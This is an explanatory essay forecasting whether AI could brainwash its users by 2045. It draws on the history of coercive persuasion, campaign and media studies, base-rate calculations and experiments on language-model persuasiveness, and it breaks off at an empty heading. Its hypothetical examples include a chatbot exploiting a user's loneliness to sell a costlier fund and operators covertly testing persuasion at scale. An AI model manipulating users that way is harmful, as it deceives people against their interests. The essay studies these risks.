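# Could AI brainwash its users by 2045? Base rates, experiments and expert forecasts

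## What would count as an AI brainwashing its users?

Brainwashing is a popular word for imposing a deep and lasting change of belief on someone against their interests or will. Journalists first used it in this sense in 1950, for political indoctrination in Communist China. People now also use it of advertising, religious sects, social media and, more recently, chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from hundreds of billions of words of text and can converse on nearly any subject. People ask them for advice and sometimes treat them as friends or partners, which raises the question of whether such a system, or whoever controls it, could change its users' beliefs on a large scale.

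Researchers disagree about how worried to be. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warn that highly persuasive AI could contribute to humanity losing control of its own future. Jones and Bergen (2024) take that danger seriously in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. But they allow that the models might add very little, either because they are no better than the best human persuaders or because opposing messages cancel out. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "brainwashing" can mean anything from a misleading advert to the destruction of a personality.

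### Where the word comes from

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence and then with the CIA, made the word "brainwashing" famous in September 1950 with a newspaper article about how the Chinese Communist Party was gaining members. According to Pick's *The history of brainwashing*, he adapted a common Chinese phrase, *xǐ nǎo*, "to wash the brain". Merriam-Webster's *'Brainwashing'* reprints an earlier use of the word, in a Times of India report from that January about a Chinese schoolteacher who had to confess his sins before an audience that included his own pupils. He ran out of things to confess after ten minutes, but the audience made him go on for two hours.

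Hunter wrote of a victim who becomes a "human robot", with new beliefs inserted into a captive body, which is a much stranger idea than forced confession. He credited hypnosis, drugs and the conditioning methods that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had tried on dogs. He was vague about the mechanism and at one point likened it to witchcraft.

The Korean War (1950–53) popularized the idea of brainwashing. Some American prisoners of war praised their captors on the radio, signed "peace" petitions or confessed to germ warfare, and twenty-one refused to go home. A few American civilians came out of Chinese prisons insisting they really had been spies, although no evidence supported this.

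Two researchers who interviewed former prisoners reached more modest conclusions. One, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, spoke with forty Chinese and Western subjects. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he preferred the term "thought reform", a translation of the Chinese government's own name for its programme. He found two elements in it: confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", and re-education, which was meant to remake them as Communists. He considered it one of the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever undertaken, but rejected the popular image of an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" method.

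The psychologist Edgar Schein and his colleagues chose the term "coercive persuasion", meaning unusually intense and prolonged persuasion in a situation that the target cannot leave. *Brainwashing*, Schein's 1960 summary, describes how it worked in the Peking prison. Guards put a Western prisoner in a cell with Chinese inmates who were further along in their own reform. Hunger, lost sleep and manacles wore down his body, and he had no contact with the outside world. His cellmates berated him around the clock for weeks or months and accepted him only as a guilty man. Schein called this stage "unfreezing". "Changing" began when the prisoner came to see his cellmates as sincere and started to judge his own past by their standards. By those standards, a chatty letter about a trip through farmland was economic intelligence for the enemy. Schein concluded that the methods were neither new nor irresistible,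 and that lasting conversions were rare.

*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) also gives a testable definition. If the word "brainwashing" is used at all, it would mean "genuine, extensive, and lasting" change in the beliefs, attitudes and values of a person who resists it. By that standard, the book counts only a small number of the American civilians as true cases and leaves out the prisoners of war.

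In the 1970s, groups opposed to "cults" used the Korean War literature on brainwashing to explain why young people were joining unfamiliar religious movements, as Shupe and Bromley recount in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing*. Their theory made a much stronger claim than the earlier one because it no longer required imprisonment, and technique alone was supposed to override a person's will. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, describe this version as holding that victims lose the power to choose, that their earlier leanings hardly matter, and that a false self covers the real one. They argue that research contradicts it, and that even among the Korean War prisoners, those who truly adopted their captors' ideas had some sympathy for those ideas beforehand. Introvigne, in *Brainwashing* (2022), adds that the theory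 is circular, since its supporters infer brainwashing from the strangeness of the beliefs and then use it to explain why anyone holds them. He reports that most scholars of religion and most American courts reject it.

These critics took part in a long and bitter dispute, and the record is a little less one-sided than they suggest. In the American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987), an ethics board rejected a task force's report on mind control in cults for lacking scientific rigour. An outside reviewer told the board that brainwashing "is not a recognized theoretical concept". The board also said, however, that it had too little information to take a position. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki later argued that his field had blacklisted the concept without refuting it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?* (2025), the historian of science Rebecca Lemov holds that elements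 of coercion and persuasion persist in cults, social media and AI. But nobody in this dispute has produced good evidence for Hunter's human robot. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that isolation and relentless group pressure change some people's beliefs, more easily if they were already inclined that way.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A chatbot can't physically confine or restrain a user, so most of what it could do to one falls under persuasion, which means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, honestly or dishonestly. Suppose a woman is choosing between two pension funds. A chatbot persuades her honestly if it shows her the fees of both, tells her where to check them and recommends the cheaper one.

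Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. A chatbot manipulates a user if it steers her towards a more expensive fund, on which its operator earns a commission, by playing on the loneliness she mentioned the evening before. Jones and Bergen draw on a test from earlier work by philosophers, based on how a person reacts when she learns what changed her mind. She will stand by the change if she made it for reasons she can inspect, but will feel "played" if she was manipulated.

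Coercion removes her options without changing her judgement. For example, the operator might lock her account, which holds all her financial records, until she signs.

Coercion is usually easy to recognise, but honest persuasion and manipulation are much harder to tell apart, especially in an experiment. Jones and Bergen point out that people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion tend to mix the two, and that some tactics sit in between. For example, a chatbot might cite five real studies in favour of a policy and leave out three against it, without saying anything false. An experiment that records only how far opinions moved also can't show whether a sound argument or an invented statistic moved them, so measured persuasiveness is an uncertain guide to the power to manipulate.

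Intention also makes brainwashing hard to define. Burtell and Woodside leave it out of their definition of AI persuasion because a system can change beliefs when nobody wanted it to. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, though Google had not wanted to convince him of this.

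### Three outcomes that someone could check in 2045

Whether AI could brainwash its users by 2045 can't be answered without defining what would count as brainwashing. Three quite different outcomes could qualify. The numerical cut-offs below are conventions, and a reader could reasonably choose others, but a forecast needs them fixed in advance.

| | Severe individual harm | Mass influence | Belief control |
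|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Some users come to hold seriously false or harmful beliefs, largely through AI use | An AI or its controller shifts a chosen belief in a sizeable share of users | An AI or its controller can set most users' beliefs on most matters at will |
| Who does it | Often nobody on purpose | A company, a government, an intruder or the AI itself | The same, with far greater power |
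| How many people | Hundreds of documented cases or more | At least one regular user in ten | More than half of users |
| How large a change | A belief that damages the person's health, safety, money or relationships | A different answer on one matter | The controller's answer on most matters, even where users began opposed |
| How lasting | At least a month | At least six months | At least a year, or until the controller picks another answer |
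| Evidence that would settle it | Dated chat logs, clinical or court records, comparison with similar non-users | Proof that someone chose the belief, plus repeated surveys with a comparison group | Controlled trials on many randomly chosen beliefs |

The criterion for severe individual harm is hard to apply because of the words "largely through". Someone sliding into a delusion may well spend more time with a chatbot because of it, which would make heavy use a symptom rather than a cause. Dated logs can help establish whether the person already held the belief or it first came up in the conversation. Lemoine's case would probably not count. His belief came from long conversations with a chatbot, but it is debatable whether it harmed him or was false in the way a delusion is.

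A shift in the polls would not be enough to show mass influence, because public opinion changes for many reasons. The best evidence would come from chance differences in exposure, for instance if a company gave a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and the two halves' opinions diverged. The means of persuasion matter as well as the size of the effect. If a chatbot used sound arguments to persuade a tenth of its users to accept vaccination, it would meet the numerical threshold, but few people would call that brainwashing. A shift of one or two users in a hundred would fall well short of the threshold but could still decide a close election.

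Belief control is the modern version of Hunter's human robot. It is an ability, so one successful propaganda campaign wouldn't show that an AI has it. In a fair trial, outsiders might write fifty questions, choose the target answer to each by tossing a coin, and count only the users who started on the other side. Governments are unlikely to allow such a trial on the general public, so the evidence would realistically come from a smaller trial with volunteers who know about the attempt and try to resist it, and from leaks out of a country where everybody has to use the same assistant.

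One person could reasonably put 95% on the first outcome, 30% on the second and under 1% on the third. These figures are illustrative, not anyone's forecast. The first requires very little, since a chatbot with 100 million users would produce a thousand cases by seriously misleading one in 100,000 of them. The second requires a controller with a motive, users who go on trusting the system, and rival sources too weak to change their minds. The third requires success with most people on most subjects, including people who object, when even imprisonment rarely produced lasting converts. The probabilities aren't independent, because anyone who had belief control could bring about mass influence at will, so the third outcome should hardly be rated more likely than the second. A forecast of "10%" is hard to interpret unless it names the outcome.

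### How researchers measure a change of belief

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with a common design. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each participant either to talk with an AI that tries to persuade them or to join a control group, which might chat with the same AI about cooking. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

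Take an invented study with 2,000 people and the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre".

| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who talked with the persuader | 48 | 57 |
| 1,000 people in the control group | 48 | 50 |

The first group rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because the topic was in the news or because people answer differently the second time. The effect of the persuasion is therefore 57 minus 50, or 7 percentage points.

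Whether 7 points is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, which the standard deviation measures. If the standard deviation is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28, or 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions are roughly bell-shaped, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 60% of it. The measured effect also varies by chance, especially in small studies. With 1,000 people in each group, the plausible range for the true effect runs from about 4.5 to 9.5 points. With 100 in each group, it would run from slightly below zero to almost 15, so the study could not rule out that there was no effect.

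An average shift of 7 points could mean that everyone moved 7 points, or that 100 people out of 1,000 moved 70 points and the rest didn't move. It does not mean that 7% of people changed sides. Only the second case resembles the mass influence described above, and readers can't tell which occurred unless researchers publish the spread of individual changes.

A rating given minutes after a conversation is also fairly weak evidence that someone has changed their mind. Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly, since their answer has no consequences for them. The arguments are also still fresh, and participants may not yet have thought of their usual objections. Burtell and Woodside use an older distinction between opinions, the answers people give when asked, and attitudes, their inclinations to approach or avoid something, which are closer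 to behaviour. They note that a person can seem persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour.

Asking participants again later solves part of this problem. If the two groups in the car study stood at 53 and 50 after six months, 3 of the original 7 points would remain. Even that figure could be misleading, because some participants will have stopped answering, and those who remain may be the ones who liked the idea. A stricter test is whether people sign a petition, give money or vote differently when no researcher is watching.

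Behaviour is good evidence of belief only when people are free to act otherwise. Schein reports that estimates of the share of American prisoners in Korea who collaborated ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on the definition of collaboration. Most of those men were trying to stay alive, and very few had come to believe what they signed.

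## How often have earlier attempts to control or change beliefs succeeded?

A forecaster who knows little about a new technology can start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For brainwashing, those cases include prison camps, religious sects, secret drug experiments, election campaigns, propaganda radio and social media. Most of these attempts failed or had small effects. A few changed what large numbers of people believed, and the conditions under which they succeeded matter more for AI than the average success rate does.

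### Prisons, sects and drug experiments

The clearest count comes from the Korean War. According to the Korean War Educator, a website on the war's history, 7,140 Americans were captured and interned. Of these, 4,418 returned, 21 refused to return and nearly all the others died, so about 0.5% of the survivors stayed with their captors. The rate of conversion was probably lower, because some of the 21 had informed on fellow prisoners and had reason to fear a court martial at home.

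Collaboration was much more common. According to *Barbed Wire Command*, a Defense Department committee considered 192 of 4,428 returned prisoners (4%) chargeable with serious misconduct. The psychologist Julius Segal studied 3,323 Army returnees and classed 15% as "participators". In a sample of these men, over three quarters had suffered little or no abuse, while 92% had responded to promises of rewards such as better food. The captors mostly got cooperation by offering rewards, which didn't require them to change anyone's mind. The sociologist Albert Biderman thought officials had exaggerated even the collaboration. According to Time's review of his book, he argued that these prisoners behaved as well as prisoners anywhere generally have.

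The 0.5% is an imperfect test, however. *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, a dissertation on the camps, argues that the Chinese and American camp authorities both realised in 1951 that their indoctrination programmes were futile, and turned to other ways of controlling prisoners. For most of their captivity, therefore, prisoners faced something weaker than an all-out effort to convert them.

Refusing to go home is also a poor measure of belief. About 14,000 of the 21,000 Chinese prisoners in United Nations hands refused repatriation, and most of them went to Taiwan. The method used for the Americans would give a conversion rate of two thirds. But many of these men had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the Communists absorbed their units, and anti-Communist prisoners used violence to control some of the compounds. Chang (2020), in *The Hijacked War*, describes a last group of 440 men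 who had been counted as refusers but then sought to return to China. Seventy of them asked only on 20 and 21 January 1954, at the end of the process.

Schein estimated that perhaps 50 Western civilians, Americans and Europeans together, went through the full treatment he called coercive persuasion. Almost all the successes came from the Peking prison. Some of those who came out professing Communist views later wondered how they could have believed them, while others kept part of what they had learned for years. Schein thought that lasting change depended on whether the new attitudes fitted a person's other values and had support from people back home. The successes were therefore an unknown fraction of about 50 people, after months or years of the most intense pressure on record.

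The sects are a better comparison for chatbots because their recruits could leave. The best-known example in the 1970s was the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called "Moonies". Some parents were so alarmed that they paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed". The sociologist Eileen Barker followed over a thousand people who had agreed to attend one of the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) says 4% were still full-time members after two years.

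*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980), an American study, found much the same. It followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day sequence of workshops. 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late.

Supporters of the mind-control theory reply that 4% is remarkably high compared with the preacher Billy Graham's crusades, where only about 1% of those attending came forward. This is a reasonable point, since the Unification Church asked far more of people than coming forward. But the thousand people in Barker's count had already shown interest by agreeing to come, and the church could not repeat the result with the general public. Barker counted fewer than 150 members in Britain when many people believed there were tens of thousands. In *The Unification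 Church* (2018), she estimates that membership in the West probably never exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s.

Groups with low recruitment rates can still do terrible harm. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died with him at Jonestown, an isolated settlement in the jungle of Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements* that not all of them went willingly. Several people were shot while trying to escape, and nearly 300 of the dead were under seventeen. She also cites research showing that Jones's People's Temple differed markedly from other new religions. Jonestown is an example of severe harm to individuals, but it is of little use for estimating the odds of controlling a whole society.

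The American government tried to control people without persuading them. The Intercept (2026) recounts that in October 1950 the CIA chose 25 North Korean prisoners for "advanced" interrogation, hoping to control a person until "he will do our bidding against his will". Its MKUltra programme pursued similar aims from 1953 to 1973. The Microdose's *Project Mind Control*, an interview with the historian John Lisle, describes experiments on thousands of people who didn't know they were subjects. Doctors gave some of them LSD or unusually strong electric shocks, and put others into drug-induced comas while a recording repeated the same phrases.

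According to the Senate hearing *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), surviving papers covered 149 subprojects. None is known to have produced a way of controlling minds. Discover reports that LSD, radiation and electroshock all failed. The doctors could disorient people and damage their memories, sometimes permanently, but they never learned how to replace what they had destroyed with a chosen belief. The record is incomplete because the CIA's leadership ordered the files destroyed in 1973. The National Security Archive (2024) has since published more than 1,200 documents, which add a lot of detail about the methods but don't show that any of them succeeded.

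### Election campaigns

Political campaigns use milder methods than prisons, but researchers can measure their effects far better. In a field experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen part of its voter list, and researchers compare how those voters and the rest of the list vote or answer a survey. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments from American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. It also reported nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again averaged zero.

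Kalla and Broockman did find exceptions. Surveys taken soon after contact showed that reaching voters long before an election moved some of them, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Campaigns also had some success when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and they put great effort into finding persuadable voters. In a later summary of their findings, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran small experiments early in its campaigns to see who was responding. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. That is a large effect for a campaign, but only about half the one in ten this forecast requires for mass influence.

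Political advertisements have a small effect on opinions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, one advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.056 points on a five-point scale, or 1.4 points on the 0–100 scale used for the car-ban example above. Support at the ballot moved by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effects were similar whether the advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, and whichever party the viewer supported. The paper's *Errata* corrects eight mistakes in the numbers but doesn't change these conclusions.

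Actual votes show much the same pattern. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times and found a small effect on the Democratic vote, measured by precinct. They also cite earlier evidence that such effects fade quickly.

These experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard hundreds, and most of these people chose a party years ago. A result of zero suggests that a newcomer to a debate with many competing messages should expect to change few votes. It doesn't mean that everything a voter has ever seen or heard had no combined effect.

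Campaigns on both sides are also getting better at finding out what works. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed modestly in persuasiveness, and the usual theories of persuasion predicted poorly which would do best. Testing was more useful than theorising, which favours anyone who can run many tests cheaply.

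### Radio, television and social media

Mass media can reach people every day for years, so they might persuade more people than a leaflet does. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007) compared American towns where cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News between 1996 and 2000 with towns where they didn't. Across 9,256 towns, the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Relatively few people watched it, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. This wide range includes the threshold of one in ten.

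In *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. Those viewers learned about events that Fox had barely covered and became, for example, more supportive of voting by post. When the payments stopped, most of them went back to Fox, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared. So even committed viewers of a partisan channel can change their minds when their information changes, but they soon return to their old source if they are free to choose.

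German radio is an unusually good case because control of it changed hands. Adena and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and bad reception. Until 1932 the Weimar government kept the Nazis off the air, and the party's vote grew more slowly where people could hear the radio. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, and by the election five weeks later radio was winning the Nazis votes. Later Nazi broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but reduced them in places that had been historically tolerant.

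Rwanda shows that a modest average effect can still be catastrophic. During the genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that received the signal with villages where hills blocked it. He attributed about 10% of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier doubted that radio was a main cause, because its reach was patchy and the perpetrators he interviewed mostly described being recruited face to face. The two findings are fairly compatible, since Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate leaves 90% of participation to other causes. Killing under orders and amid threats does not prove that the killers had adopted a new belief.

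Social media prompted similar fears, and in 2020 Meta let academics run large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the American presidential election. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 Facebook users. After three months, none of eight measures of political attitudes had changed detectably. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also found no detectable change in polarisation. Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote, which had little effect on most of their political views.

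These studies are large and careful, but they are only indirect evidence about brainwashing. Nobody at Meta was trying to give the participants a chosen belief. The experiments changed or removed participants' ordinary feeds for a few weeks or months, while their friends, newspapers and television channels stayed the same. Critics also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the "usual" feed may not have been typical.

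### What the large effects had in common

The clearest difference is whether the persuaders had competition. Fox News competed with CNN, and every campaign that advertised had an opponent, but the Nazis after 1933 and the Chinese Communists after 1949 silenced their opponents. According to Schein, the Chinese party controlled newspapers, films, loudspeakers and even village story-tellers, and claimed it could mobilise 15% of the population to propagandise the other 85%. It put people into study groups of ten or twelve, where members could raise doubts but everyone else had to argue for the official line until all agreed.

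The length of exposure also matters. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, is probably the best evidence that indoctrination can have a deep and lasting effect. In surveys from 1996 and 2006, half a century after the regime fell, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely to be committed antisemites as the population as a whole. They had heard the message at school, in the Hitler Youth and on the radio throughout childhood, whereas the CNN experiment lasted a month.

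But even there, prior sympathy made a large difference. The effect was strongest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. This fits the pattern in the radio study and Schein's finding that conversion in the Peking prison required some predisposition. Propaganda seems to be much better at strengthening a belief people half hold than at reversing one they hold firmly.

People are easier to persuade on subjects they have thought little about. Kalla and Broockman found no effect from canvassing about presidential candidates, but HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* mentions that their experiments on canvassing about LGBTQ rights found large and lasting effects. A voter in a general election can go by party labels and has usually made up her mind, but she may never have had a serious conversation about transgender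 people.

A monopoly on information has limits too. Foreign visitors to China in the 1950s reported that everyone looked, spoke and acted alike, but when Mao invited criticism with the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom", he got a burst of it. Defectors also said that many groups went through their study sessions superficially. Schein concluded that the effects were uneven, with more success among the young. East Germany's ruling party controlled schools and domestic media for four decades, yet its successor won 16% of the vote in the free election of March 1990. Most East Germans could receive West German television, so the party's monopoly was incomplete, but the result is still hard to reconcile with any strong form of mind control.

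On the other hand, people whose information is restricted don't always look for more. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on foreign news. The students' habits and opinions changed, and stayed changed, only when the researchers also encouraged them to read foreign news, for instance with paid quizzes. A controller may therefore not need a complete monopoly on information, as long as most people are content with what they have.

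### Turning the record into a starting probability

A forecaster now has to turn this record into a number. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It estimates the chance of success in the next case as

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

For the question of whether AI will give one actor control over people's beliefs, a natural reference class is earlier mass media in open societies: cheap newspapers, cinema, radio, television, the web and social media. None of the six gave anyone that control. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 12.5%, that AI will.

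The rule assumes that, before any cases come in, the true success rate, *p*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less plausible. Averaging all values of *p*, weighted by this chance, gives 1 / (*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero even when something has never happened.

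With only six cases, the estimate also depends mostly on the 1 and 2 that the rule adds. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, which is a strange starting estimate for something as extreme as belief control. A common alternative adds 0.5 and 1 instead, which gives 0.5/7, or about 7%. Someone who starts out thinking belief control is very unlikely will get a still lower estimate. The 12.5% mostly reflects how little six failures can rule out.

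The choice of reference class matters even more, as these versions show. The counts of successes under state monopolies are rough judgements, and someone else reading the same history could dispute them.

| Reference class | Outcome | Successes / cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mass media in open societies | Belief control | 0 / 6 | 12.5% |
| The same six media, counted separately in 20 countries | Belief control | 0 / 120 | 0.8% |
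| Five states with a near-monopoly of information | Belief control | 0 / 5 | 14% |
| The same states, if North Korea counts as a success | Belief control | 1 / 5 | 29% |
| The same states, if only East Germany counts as a failure | Mass influence | 4 / 5 | 71% |

The five states are Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Mao's China, East Germany and North Korea. It is unclear whether North Korea belongs among the successes, because outsiders can't survey its people and those who leave aren't typical. Counting it as a success doubles the estimate. The last row is much higher because mass influence is far easier to achieve, and a state that controls the schools for a generation can probably achieve it.

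Laplace's rule gives 0.8% when each medium is split by country, which turns six cases into 120. This estimate is no more trustworthy than the one from six cases, because the split adds little information. Once cinema has failed to control anyone in France, cinema in Belgium is hardly an independent test. The rule treats cases as independent draws with the same chance of success, and historical cases rarely meet that condition.

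These versions also have no deadline. They estimate whether AI would succeed as the next medium, however long that takes. A forecaster could add a deadline by counting years instead. From 1833, when the first successful penny newspaper appeared in New York, through the end of 2026, open societies have had 194 calendar years of mass media without belief control. Applied to years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one success in the 19 years from 2027 through 2045 at 19 / (194 + 19 + 1), or about 9%. But this assumes that every year carries the same risk, which is doubtful if the technology is changing quickly.

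Barker's figures are shares of people, not counts of successful programmes, so they can't be used in the formula. They are more useful for checking what size of effect to expect. Among people interested enough to attend a workshop, about 10% joined and 4% stayed for two years. The 10% rate would just meet the threshold for mass influence and the 4% rate would miss it, even though the contact was far more intense than most chatbot users have.

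### Whether AI belongs in any of these classes

All these estimates depend on AI being comparable to radio, a sect or a propaganda ministry, and it only partly resembles each of them. A popular chatbot can reach as many people as a broadcaster and also answer each person's objections, as a canvasser or a cellmate can. In the past nobody could do both, because private conversation needed one persuader for every few people. The Unification Church's members, for example, worked long hours to win a handful of recruits.

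The ability to hold a conversation is not enough reason to expect AI to differ, since Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also talked to voters face to face and on average changed no votes. A stronger reason is that AI could be used to search for what works. Working America gained its 5.6 votes per 100 conversations by testing and then concentrating on the voters who responded. A chatbot's operator could in principle run such tests constantly, on millions of users and thousands of topics. The many small effects in the campaign studies might then add up. But they might be small because most people's opinions are hard to move, in which case better testing would soon stop helping.

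Slant is also harder to see in a chatbot than in a newspaper. Anyone can read a partisan newspaper, and its rivals usually complain about its slant. Chatbot conversations are private, and different users can get different answers. That would weaken the competition that has kept effects small in open societies, though users can still switch chatbots or read the news.

The past may also be a poor guide because AI systems improve every year, while human persuaders have changed little. Radio propagandists in 1990 were about as clever as those in 1930, but one AI system's failure is weaker evidence that its successors will fail. The journalist Stephen Kinzer, who wrote a biography of MKUltra's director, raised the point in testimony to a congressional task force. Kinzer (2026) conceded that mind control may well have been a myth in 1963, but asked whether it still is after six decades of advances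 in neuroscience and AI. He offered no evidence that anyone has succeeded since.

Forecasters still have good reason to stay close to the base rates from earlier attempts. Radio, television and social media were each unlike any earlier technology, but people mostly overestimated their power over minds. The strongest effects on record also came from prisons and school systems, and a chatbot is backed by neither unless a government arranges it. A forecaster could reasonably start near 10% for belief control, then move far up or down based on direct evidence of what AI systems can do.

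## How persuasive are language models compared with people?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which language models and people try to persuade the same kind of audience. Until early 2025, the two were mostly about equally persuasive. Newer models have since been more persuasive than debating champions and professional fundraisers, although very little of the change in opinion lasts for months.

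### Written arguments and live debates

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as people. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* They found no difference in how much AI and humans influenced attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

In April 2024 Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could write as persuasively as people. It asked people to write about 250 words in support of a claim and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. The models argued for the same 56 claims, on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, where few readers would have firm views. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The human arguments changed ratings the most,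 but their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was small enough that chance could explain it. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. However, the human writers were not experts, and most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all, which makes small differences hard to detect.

Readers of a written argument can't get replies to their objections, so researchers next tested live debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave 900 participants a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. Each participant debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some human and AI opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive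 than a human opponent "64.4% of the time".

The 64.4% figure compares pairs of participants. If one person who debated the informed GPT-4 and one who debated a human were picked at random, the person who debated GPT-4 would end up agreeing more with their opponent in 64.4% of cases, excluding ties. An even match would be 50%. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of participants. It comes from the odds of greater agreement, which were 1.81 times as high with GPT-4, since 1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 0.644. The plausible range for that ratio is 1.26 to 2.61.

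In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Part of this advantage arose because people who debated each other tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue, while people who debated GPT-4 did not.

Without the personal information, GPT-4 had no clear edge over humans. The experiment can't establish that the information helped, though the paper originally concluded that it had. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, the researchers reported a calculation error. When they directly compared GPT-4 with and without the information, the gap had a P value of 0.07. This means that if the information made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual cut-off of 5%.

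Neither of these experiments gave the audience much reason to care about being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers. They also paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Each question had two options and the researchers randomly chose which one to argue for, so a persuader with no influence would have scored 50%. Claude added about 17.5 percentage points to that and the humans about 10.

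Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question, while the humans' success rate stayed flat. This seems to be partly because quiz takers noticed when Claude argued for wrong answers. After it had argued for an answer that a quiz taker was confident was wrong, that person followed 61% of its later suggestions, down from 73%. Quiz takers who caught a human doing the same kept trusting that person about as much as before. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over humans.

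Opinions on school uniforms and trivia do little to shape how someone sees the world. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested beliefs that matter more to a person's worldview by having people who believed in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the conversations durably reduced belief in theories ranging from faked moon landings to vaccine plots. This is important because many people think argument cannot change such beliefs. But the study did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, and GPT-4 was moving people towards the truth, which is presumably easier than moving them away from it.

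### Seven studies with an average near zero

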